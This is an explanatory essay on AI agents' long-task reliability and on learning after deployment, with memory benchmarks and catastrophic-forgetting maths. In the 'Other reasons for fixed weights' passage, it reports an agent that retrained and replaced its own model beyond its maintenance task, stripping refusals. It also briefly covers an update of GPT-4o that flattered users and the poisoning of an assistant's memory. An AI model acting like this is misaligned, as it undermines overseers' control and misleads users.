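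That run went wrong because of a small false belief that the model never checked. Errors of this kind matter more as a project gets longer. Suppose an agent makes, on average, one serious mistake in work that would take a person ten hours, so about eight in an 80-hour project. If it notices and repairs 90% of them, each independently of the others, it has about a 45% chance of ending with none left. If it repairs only half, the chance is about 2%. In programming, a test suite catches many of these mistakes, but a market analysis has no comparable automatic check for a wrong assumption.

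Models also tend to stay with their first attempt. Epoch's graders saw this in research tasks, where the models reused existing ideas and relied on whatever they had produced first. This may be partly because, after a few hours, the context window is full of text based on the original plan. A poor plan has little time to do harm in a two-hour task. Over two weeks, a poor choice of database on the first morning can do more damage than all the later mistakes combined.

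Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model that reviews its own work will approve the first draft too often. This is one reason a single comment from a researcher can rescue a session at OpenAI that the agent would not have rescued alone.

The hardest fault to fix may be poor judgement about what matters. The models Epoch tested struggled to pick out the key findings in research. Similarly, when METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poor measures of success and gave priority to the wrong information. Models get little practice at judging what matters from automatically scored training tasks, because the person who wrote the task has already decided what counts as success. In a real project, somebody has to make that decision first and revise it as results come in.

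These faults make each other worse. An agent that has chosen the wrong measure will see its scores on that measure improve, so it has no reason to abandon its first plan or look for errors.

### Projects lasting weeks

Critics in 2024 were right that the models of the time could not do multi-week tasks. METR's curve would give o1 a 1 or 2% chance of finishing an 80-hour task, but this estimate extends the curve to tasks more than 100 times as long as o1's horizon. There is no well-known case of a 2024 model completing such a project on its own. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Backlund and Petersson, models lost track even when the work was as easy as ordering crisps.

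Current models sometimes succeed at long tasks, at least when the goal is exact. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game to another system. Each job would take a person many weeks or months. The agents did them imperfectly, but better than you would expect from taking their time horizons literally.

The C compiler project illustrates the conditions that help models finish long tasks. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. It cost about $20,000, ran to about 100,000 lines and could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini built the harness and the tests, while the agents wrote the compiler itself. At one stage all the agents kept hitting the same bug when compiling the kernel and overwriting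 each other's fixes, so Carlini had an established compiler handle most of the files, which let each agent look for faults in a different part. Few projects have a finished version of the product to compare against. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, as also happens in long projects run by people.

Based on the curves described in the previous section, a model with a 40-hour horizon, roughly today's level, has a 25–35% chance of finishing a tidy 80-hour task and a 3–20% chance of finishing a 200-hour one. An 80% chance of finishing the 80-hour task would require a horizon of 250 to 530 hours. Models would reach that range between about September 2027 and January 2028 if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. They would take longer to reach the same success rate on messier tasks, but nobody has measured how much longer.

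METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release and judged that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks. The tests covered 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally beat the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions.

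A model could complete a third of such projects, or all of them with an hour of supervision a day, and still fall short of "fully and reliably". METR called the evaluation preliminary, and its tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do, so the opinion also relied on past trends and some information from Anthropic. The model evaluated was from June, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 five months later. At METR's pace, the horizon would grow about two and a half times in that period. That much growth would make success on multi-week projects considerably more common, but not reliable.

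Running a business is a harder test of long work because nobody specifies the steps and results come slowly. An AI agent that ran a shop in San Francisco reportedly lost about $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, especially at San Francisco rents, so the loss alone doesn't show that the agent ran the shop badly. Judging that would require comparing it with a person running a similar shop nearby with the same starting money. Still, the agent kept a real shop going for four months, while the Claude of 2024 could not reliably keep a simulated vending machine in stock.

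## What it means to learn after deployment

A person who has run a shop for four months is usually better at it than on the first day. Critics said in 2024 that a language model would not improve with experience like this, because its weights stayed fixed while people used it. They were right about the weights, but an assistant can also improve in other ways, and people who disagree about whether models learn on the job are often thinking of different kinds of improvement.

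### Five ways an assistant could improve

Suppose a twelve-person furniture importer starts using an AI assistant to deal with its suppliers. In the first week, the office manager tells it that the factory in Porto closes for August. She also keeps rewriting its emails because they are so polite that suppliers ignore them. She wants it to remember the closure and write better emails.

Within one conversation, she gets both. The closure is in the context window, and once two of her rewritten emails are there too, the model writes a blunter third draft. This is in-context learning, and its effect ends when the text leaves the window.

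The harness can also save notes and put them back into the context window the next morning. A note about the August closure works as well as remembering it would, but a note such as "be firmer with suppliers" works less well because its value depends on how the model interprets it each time. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a model that relies on stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

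Meanwhile, the developer may train its next version on conversations from many customers. That version might write slightly blunter emails for everyone, but it is unlikely to have learned the Porto factory's holidays from one line among millions, and the firm might well object if it had.

The firm could instead pay for a private copy, tuned on a few hundred of its own emails. A popular method leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, which Transformer compares to a sticky note with your own changes in a cookbook. The copy then writes in the firm's style without instructions. But its weights are fixed again once the tuning ends, so if the firm's taste changes, somebody has to gather new examples and tune it again.

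The last possibility is that the weights change with each experience. A supplier's failure to reply would shift them a little, and nobody would have to assemble examples. Of the five, this is the closest to how people learn. It is technically hard because new training tends to damage old abilities. Developers also had reasons not to want it. Hostile users could teach such a model to be racist, as Transformer points out. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing.

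| Way of learning | What changes | How long the effect lasts | 2024 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The input | Until the text leaves the window | All of them; Gemini 1.5 Pro had the most room, up to 2 million tokens |
| Stored notes | A file or database | Until somebody deletes the note | ChatGPT saved short notes about users; Anthropic was still exploring memory for Claude |
| Retraining by the developer | The weights of a later version | As long as later versions keep it | OpenAI trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out; Anthropic did so only with permission |
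| Private copy | The weights of one customer's copy | Until the next tuning | OpenAI offered it for GPT-4o from August, and Google for some Gemini models; Anthropic did not offer it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Weights that change with each experience | The weights of the model in use | Until later learning overwrites it | None |

### Storing experience and learning from it

The August closure and the emails are different kinds of lesson. In *Continual Learning* (2025), machine-learning researcher Christian Henning distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them, which involves generalising across tasks and adapting to a changing world. He gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A log would fix that, but it would not by itself lead the robot to work out that the ferns by the window need water more often than the others.

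Researchers showed long ago that a neural network can learn to control an external memory, writing facts to it and reading them back. Henning thinks mastering such a memory would be real progress for a system that already had all the skills it needed, but wouldn't be continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills from a stream of experience without losing earlier ones.

That condition about skills matters a lot for frontier models because they already have many skills when they are deployed. The furniture importer's assistant could write a blunt email on its first day. It just didn't know that this office wanted one, so a short note fixes most of the problem. Judging which late shipments will resolve without help is harder, because someone who has dealt with 200 of them has a feel for it that nobody in the office could write down.

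However, a model could find the pattern by reading notes on all 200 shipments together in its context window. It would then have learned from experience, in Henning's sense, with no change to its weights. So his distinction is good, but it doesn't exactly match the difference between notes and weights.

Henning also argues that any confident date for AGI is an illusion. He notes that Hendrycks and colleagues had scored AI at effectively zero for storing long-term memories, and argues that nobody can extrapolate from an ability with no measurable progress. His conclusion follows only if general intelligence requires continual learning.

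### Patel's argument about employees

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, did more than anyone to put this gap at the centre of the debate. Patel (2025) had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build tools for the podcast with language models. He rated the models five out of ten on short, text-only jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post.

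He thinks people's usefulness at work comes less from raw intelligence than from the months they spend absorbing context, examining their own failures and picking up small improvements. His editors became very good by noticing what the audience responded to and what he cared about, and nobody had to design a training course for each part of their job.

A model, by contrast, starts every session at the same level. When Patel wrote an essay with one, the first few paragraphs it drafted were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, it made good suggestions for the next one. That improvement was lost when the session ended.

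Patel doesn't think better instructions can make up for this. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next pupil, who reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however carefully the teacher refines the notes.

If all this is right, a high test score doesn't show that a model can do an employee's job. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, for any white-collar work. Willison's *AGI is still a decade away* quotes Patel's interview with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who proposed a similar test. Karpathy suggested thinking of an agent as an employee or intern and asking when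 you would prefer to give it the work.

The claim about instructions is the weakest part of Patel's argument. Playing the saxophone depends on breath and lips, which are hard to describe in words, and his pupils get only one attempt each. Office work is mostly words, and an agent can draft an email twenty times in a session with all the earlier drafts in view. Patel has a better example from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary of the session had left out the reason for it. This happened even though programming is well suited to notes, but a fuller note would have prevented it.

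Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this in a comment on Patel's essay but argued that the difference was one of degree. He said that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own results and need more examples to learn the same thing, but he thought both weaknesses were shrinking. Greenblatt also suspected that simple tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet built an easy-to-use feature for it. For autonomous programming, he thought ordinary confusion held models back more than an inability to learn.

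In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on what developers were doing. They were paying for large numbers of practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. Patel argued that this training is wasted effort if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

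One objection is that it's more efficient to teach a skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel concedes this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to the workplace. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at dinner with her said training a model to do this would be easy. It would be, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day.

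Another objection is that developers only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then work out how to make models learn after deployment. Patel replied that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so the developers must expect to need that skill for something else.

This evidence is weaker than Patel makes it sound. A company that expected on-the-job learning in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel this year. The continued spending does suggest that developers did not expect on-the-job learning within months. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that supplies such training material at $10 billion.

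Patel's view of the gap has hardly changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030, and *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) gives his reasons. A year earlier, he had found it very implausible that models without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build AGI. He now thinks they may soon match the best people at AI research, because its results are easy to check, and that the missing abilities will follow. So the best-known advocate of on-the-job learning still thinks AGI needs it, but no longer thinks AI must have it before it can help build AGI.

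### Whether context and memory are enough

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in the newsletter Interconnects to Patel's first essay. He thinks Patel wants models to learn as people do, and he compares this to judging an aeroplane by how closely it resembles a bird. Lambert thinks language models will never learn continually the way people do, but systems built around them will, and users won't be able to tell the difference.

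Lambert calls this a systems problem rather than a learning problem, because hardly anyone has given a model the information an employee picks up at work. All the writing on Interconnects is about 500,000 tokens, which already fitted into some models' context windows in 2025, but Lambert had never tried putting it there. Lambert expected stronger models with more context and better memory to solve the rest of the problem, with better handling of personal context in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

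Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said new programmers may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context window and starts work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what people learned. Amodei answered that in such a case the window had supplied everything a person needed to learn on the job. Both points seem right, and together they imply that the window is a good substitute for experience wherever the work leaves a full written record.

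In a sponsor's message alongside *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes an agent his office uses. It reads rough cuts of interviews, uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits, and sends him its best candidates for clips. Choosing clips was one of the jobs he had rated five out of ten. The message is an advertisement, so it is poor evidence of how well the agent works, and people still do the editing. But the agent works from stored notes, much as Lambert predicted.

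*When Memories Get Good* goes further, arguing that context and memory can replace weight changes for most practical purposes, although its proposal for training models to use them is an untested sketch. Several people building alternatives disagree. Dan Biderman, a founder of the start-up Engram, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that sticky notes are valuable but that people also come back to work the next day with some new intuition about where to look. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) argue in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that lessons eventually have to move into the weights, because the working memory a model needs grows with every token in its context window and can soon take up more space than the weights.

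A more radical objection is that a set of fixed skills is not general intelligence, however large the set. The world changes, so a skill that can't change suits only past conditions. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of it, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that do this.

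In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat KataGo, a program much better than any professional, in 14 games out of 15. He used a trick that another program had found, and it kept working because KataGo did not learn from one game to the next. A human champion would surely have caught on after a few defeats.

A language model is less fixed than KataGo, since it could have the record of the lost games in its context window. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning between requests, although its weights were the same. The sceptics' argument works against KataGo, but against a language model they can only argue that what it learns stays in the window or in notes, and may not build up over months as a person's skill does.

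### A person who forms few new memories

People with severe anterograde amnesia can reason but form few new memories. The best-known patient is Henry Molaison, who in 1953 had an operation for epilepsy that removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. William Scoville, the surgeon, and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that Molaison had scored 112 on an intelligence test two years after the operation, slightly more than before it. He had been talking to another doctor just before he came into the examining room, but he denied that anyone had spoken to him.

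Few people would say that Molaison had stopped being generally intelligent. If he was still generally intelligent, then general intelligence does not require the ability to store new facts for more than a few minutes, so a lack of lasting memory alone does not disqualify a model.

The same case barely weakens Patel's argument. Molaison later worked at a rehabilitation centre, where he mounted cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. After six months of going there every weekday, he could not describe the place or the work. He was intelligent, but he couldn't have learned the importer's suppliers, and no office would have hired him to deal with them. Under a definition based on jobs, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, a similar inability to learn can therefore count against a model even if it doesn't count against the model's intelligence.

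Unlike a model, Molaison could still gain a skill by practice, even though he didn't remember practicing. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. A 2024 model with stored notes was closer to the reverse, as it could look up the previous day's work but had gained nothing from doing it. His case therefore doesn't show that a mind can do without all lasting learning, because he still had one kind.

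Molaison also had 27 years of ordinary life behind him, in which he had learned to do things and seen the results. Defenders of language models can reply that pretraining plays a similar part, though it consists mostly of predicting text that people wrote. They can also reply that a model can keep a whole book in its context, while Molaison lost track as soon as something distracted him.

### A model with a very long context

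Suppose the importer's assistant never had to drop anything from its window. An office worker might read and write 30,000 tokens a day, or about 22,000 words. A million-token window would then hold nearly seven weeks of work, and the two-million-token window that Gemini 1.5 Pro had in 2024 would hold about three months. Six months would take just under four million tokens.

If the model used all of that text well, the manager would have an assistant that got better with time although its weights never changed. Such an assistant would be a counterexample to the claim that an AI has to change its weights to learn on the job. It would still be consistent with the claim that general intelligence requires learning, because the assistant does learn. Sceptics who start from the fixed weights often treat these two claims as one.

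A model may not use a long context window well. Patel told Amodei that people see the quality of a model's work decline as its window fills. Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on short inputs and then sell it for long ones, and he called it an engineering problem. But he also described in-context learning as a little weaker and more short-term than the learning a person does on the job.

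The calculation above also assumes a human pace of work. Biderman expects that people using AI will soon generate tens of millions of tokens a day. At ten million tokens in an eight-hour day, a million-token window would hold less than an hour of work. A transcript also leaves out some of what an employee notices, such as that a supplier always sounds nervous on the phone before a delay.

### A model replaced every month by a better one

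An office might not care whether its assistant learns if a better one replaces it every month. The manager would see the emails improve either way, and she may not know why. Releases are not far from that pace now. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra little more than two months after GPT-6 Astra, and invertedpassion notes that releases have been speeding up.

This case shows that a model's performance in use can improve steadily without the model itself learning. The learner is the developer's whole operation, including its staff, training runs and data. On Chollet's definition, the intelligence also belongs to that operation.

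Replacing the assistant with a better model every month still doesn't provide an experienced colleague, though. Each new model is more capable than the last, but none has dealt with the Porto factory. Notes can pass on the holiday dates, but anything the previous assistant learned and didn't write down is lost. General improvement may also miss the abilities that a particular office needs. In Patel's September discussion, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, describes a cycle in which people greet a new model as AGI and find after about a month that it has started to feel dumb. The model hasn't changed in that time, but its users have found its weak points, and it can't work on them.

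More frequent updates could close some of this gap if they included what happened at work. Someone who helped write *AI 2027* suggested, in a comment on Patel's first essay, that developers might add a training run every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs. This would help the importer only if its own data went into its own copy. Few firms would want a shared model to reveal their suppliers' terms to a competitor. But if a private copy were trained well every night on that day's work, the assistant would start each morning with the previous day's lessons in its weights, and there would be little difference left between replacing a model and having it learn.

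## Methods for learning after deployment and their results

Training a private copy of the model every night on the day's work would use the same algorithm that produced the original. The hard part is preventing each night's training from damaging abilities the model already had.

### How new training damages old skills

Training changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps. If $L_B$ is the loss on some new material, meaning a measure of how badly the model does on it, one step is

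$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_B(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L_B$ lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Old skills don't appear in this formula. Their loss $L_A$ changes anyway, because they use the same weights, and the change is approximately

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, \nabla L_B^{\top} H_A \nabla L_B$$

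When both gradients point the same way, the first term lets training on the new task improve the old one too. But a model that has learned the old task well is near the lowest point of $L_A$, where $\nabla L_A$ is close to zero and this benefit disappears. The last term remains, where $H_A$ measures how sharply the old loss curves upwards. The damage is tiny after one step, but it grows with roughly the square of the distance the weights have moved, so a long run of training on new material alone can wreck an old skill.

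Take a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its old skill depends heavily on $a$ and hardly at all on $b$:

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[100(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2\right]$$

The model performs the old task perfectly when both weights equal 1. A new task requires them to add up to 4, so $L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-4)^2$. Ordinary training raises both weights equally and stops at $a = b = 2$. This reduces the loss on the new task from 2 to 0 but raises the loss on the old task from 0 to 50.5. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ would have solved the new task equally well and raised the old task's loss to only 2.

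Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The short history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces its discovery to experiments in 1989 that trained a network on one task after another. The classic remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. It adds a penalty to the new loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

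$\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old training, so the bracket measures how far the weight has moved since. $F_i$ is the weight's importance to the old task. To estimate it, one runs the model on old material, measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the log-probability of each output, and averages the squares of these measurements. Statisticians call this average the Fisher information. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull is stronger for more important weights.

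With $F = (100, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, training in the example ends near $a = 1.02$ and $b = 2.80$. The new loss is 0.016, almost as low as before, and the old loss is 1.6 instead of 50.5.

Kirkpatrick's team trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. It kept far more of its skill at the earlier games than a network with ordinary training, but it did not play as well as ten separate networks. The method is harder to apply to a language model because somebody has to supply old material on which to measure $F$, and a frontier model has more skills than anyone could list. The penalty also treats each weight separately, though skills depend on combinations of weights, and each new task adds more penalties, which leave the weights less free to change for the next one. Other methods mix old examples into the new training or give each task some weights of its own.

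Continual learning already helps in narrow systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations. The model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at predicting maintenance needs for the old ones, and keeping all the sensor data and retraining from scratch was often infeasible. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included simple retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration. The setting was narrow, however, because Bosch knew exactly which 25 abilities it wanted to keep.

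### Other reasons for fixed weights

Forgetting is not the only reason for developers to hesitate before updating a deployed model's weights. Privacy is another. A manager can delete a line from a file of notes, but nobody has a dependable way to remove one email's effect from a model's weights, short of restoring an earlier version. In experiments by the security company Irregular, a coding agent with a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model behind the application without being told to. That model also powered future copies of the agent. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* found that such training can leave recoverable information in the weights and remove a model's learned refusals.

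Attackers can also poison the input a model learns from, sometimes more subtly than by teaching it to be racist. A fraudster could send the furniture importer invoices with a false bank account until the assistant learned to treat that account as normal. The same trick can corrupt a memory file, but a person can at least open the file and look for the false account.

Another problem, which Choi raised, is that safety tests go out of date. A copy that changed every night would need retesting every morning, and a developer with a separate copy for each of 10,000 business customers would have to test them all. The developer would also lose some of the savings from running many customers' requests through the same weights together.

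### Temporary training

Test-time training avoids several of these problems because it discards the changes afterward. Suppose one of Chollet's grid puzzles comes with three worked examples. A program uses one as a practice question, with the other two as its examples, then makes many more exercises by rotating and reflecting the grids. The model trains briefly on these exercises, answers the real question, and returns to its original weights.

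To keep this cheap, the program usually trains a small adapter. If $W$ is a large table of weights, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of width 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Test-time training reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in the 2024 ARC Prize contest, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-4o, without such training, had scored about 5% on puzzles of this kind, although the contestants had built their systems specifically for them. A year later, a team from Nvidia won the contest with 24% on a harder set, using a model with only 4 billion weights, test-time training and a large supply of artificial puzzles. Brief changes to the weights can therefore help a small model a great deal with an unfamiliar problem, but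 they don't let it build up experience, because it starts every puzzle with the same weights.

### Models that write their own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to make lasting changes to a model. In the inner loop of their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage, writes out its implications and trains on what it wrote. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. An outer loop of reinforcement learning selects the written implications that raised the model's score and trains it to write more like them.

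Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, while training on SEAL's notes gave 47.0%, slightly more than training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Zweiger and colleagues also let a very small model choose its own settings for test-time training on grid puzzles. Its success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% without the outer loop. The puzzle result is less impressive than it looks because it comes from 40 attempts at eight puzzles, all of which they chose because the model could solve them with the right settings.

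SEAL is slow because testing each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds of training and questioning. It also needs questions with known answers to determine which notes were good. The importer's office has no such questions about the Porto factory, and writing them would take longer than telling the assistant about the August closure.

SEAL also showed forgetting, getting worse at earlier passages as it learned new ones. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that measures how much each proposed change would damage existing knowledge, and rejects the change or scales it down if the damage is too great. This is a sensible precaution, but the gate can only protect abilities that it measures.

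### Weights that change at different speeds

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) changes the design of the network. In an ordinary language model, the context changes with every token, and the weights never change after training. Hope, Google's experimental model, has blocks of weights that update at various rates between these extremes. A passing detail can therefore affect a fast block without disturbing the slower ones, where longer-lasting patterns collect. Hope also has a component that learns to modify its own update rule.

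Google reported that the design was better than comparable ones at continual learning and at using long inputs. However, the paper states that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general" and describes it as a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size has to drop something to make room. If so, the practical goal is to choose well what to forget, as people mostly do. Google is not known to have used the design in any of its leading Gemini models.

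### Training on live users

Some companies approximate continual learning by retraining a deployed model very often. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes programming tools, described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor released a new version several times a day, recorded which suggestions people accepted, and used that data for the next round of reinforcement learning. Releasing a version and gathering enough data took one and a half to two hours.

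Cursor's example of a reward was 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for speaking up is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when users are more than 25% likely to accept it. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

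Cursor's model does improve from experience, but it learns from the average experience of all its users, so one firm's unusual conventions hardly affect it. The method also depends on quick, reliable feedback, and whether a user accepts a line of code is unusually close to that. OpenAI got a worse result with GPT-4o in April 2025, when it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good.

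As of December 2026, no leading model on sale is known to update its weights continually as people use it. *Continual Learning Exam* used fixed weights for every model it tested, including the Chinese model Doubao-Seed-Evolving, whose name suggests continual updating.

### Memory files and retrieval

The products people can buy combine a fixed model with stored notes. When the notes grow too long to include in full, a retrieval system selects some of them. It turns every note and every new request into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then inserts the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. This works well for "the Porto factory closes in August" when somebody asks about August deliveries, but badly for "be blunter with suppliers", because that note matters for nearly every email without being similar in meaning to any of them.

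*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on work with hidden patterns to discover. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with unhelpful names, in which some prices are in dollars and others in cents. An agent that works out these quirks early needs far fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

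Their measure separates learning from ability. They run each system with its memory and again with a fresh start for every question, then calculate

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $r$ is the average reward. A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with its memory has a gain of 25%, because it has captured 15 of the 60 points available.

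Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain across six kinds of task, 25.4%, with its full history in the context window and no memory system. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. A more elaborate system, which maintained a playbook of lessons for GPT-5.4, cost the most to run and gained 8.6%. With GPT-5.4, a retrieval system called Mem0 gained 20.2% and plain context 20.1%, so Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory is a little too strong. Still, none of the memory systems improved much on plain context. Stored lessons often did harm, because agents generalised from too little evidence or kept conclusions that the feedback contradicted.

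These sequences had at most 90 problems, so they provide little evidence of how well an assistant would learn in its second year of use, when its full history would no longer fit in its context window.

### Whether agents improve with practice

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2024 model, GPT-4o, and two later ones, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, on sequences of 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance. After every task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise instructions for itself. Experience helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, excluding runs with no valid output.

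Averaged over the five fields, with every run included, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.21 to 0.28 out of 1, GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.56 to 0.64, and Opus 4.7's from 0.55 to 0.61. GPT-4o, the 2024 model, gained about as many points as the newer ones, but it had much more room to improve. It closed only about 9% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 19% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 14% for Opus. GPT-4o also wrote more instructions than the stronger agents and reused them less. It could learn from experience in 2024 if someone built the harness, but it was bad at turning one case into a general lesson.

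Some of these gains may be shallow. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on healthcare questions with one exact answer rose from 32% to 86%, and a jump that large could partly come from learning how the examiners wanted answers written. Guan and colleagues also compared agents that wrote instructions with agents that just kept the earlier tasks and feedback in context, and the two did almost equally well on average.

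A test published in November 2026 looked at research work. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, had five agents build predictive models for a series of related problems, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while another started afresh every time. To measure how early an agent found good solutions, they averaged its best score so far over the whole period:

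$$U = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^{T} r_{\text{best}}(t)\, dt$$

An agent that finds an 80-point solution after six minutes and never improves on it gets 64. If it needs 15 minutes, it gets 40.

All five agents did better on this measure when they kept their state, with gains ranging from 3 points for GPT-5.4 to 21 for Kimi K3. The copies that kept their state led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 at the deadline, when just two of the five were still ahead. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished very slightly worse with experience. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, so the small differences at the deadline aren't meaningful, but the early lead is too large to dismiss.

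Speed is part of what an employer gets from an experienced worker, but Patel was complaining about quality. His editors' work got better over the months, while the quality of the final work in this test hardly changed. Half-hour problems may be too short to show such improvement, since a fresh agent had time to catch up.

The *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. It has 120 sequences of five connected assignments, written by people in the relevant jobs. An agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, a chip engineer starts by reviewing possible upgrades to a processor and ends by writing the notice that tells customers about its faults. Claude Opus 5, with one chance to revise after feedback, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 28 sequences.

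That figure is easy to misread because an agent that fails the first assignment is also marked as failing the four it never sees. Opus reached the last assignment in 40 sequences and passed it in 28 of them, so its performance didn't obviously decline as the work went on, although the sequences that got that far were probably the easier ones. The score also doesn't measure learning, which, as the paper acknowledges, would require running the same agents again and wiping their memory before each sequence.

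### Unfamiliar games and kept reasoning

The best results for learning within a task come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. The model can press a few keys or click a square, and has to work out from the effects what the pieces do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

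The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needed, $a$, compared with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap so that a lucky shortcut can't earn an enormous bonus. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one.

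ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game in the benchmark. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it went into the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI estimates from the records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

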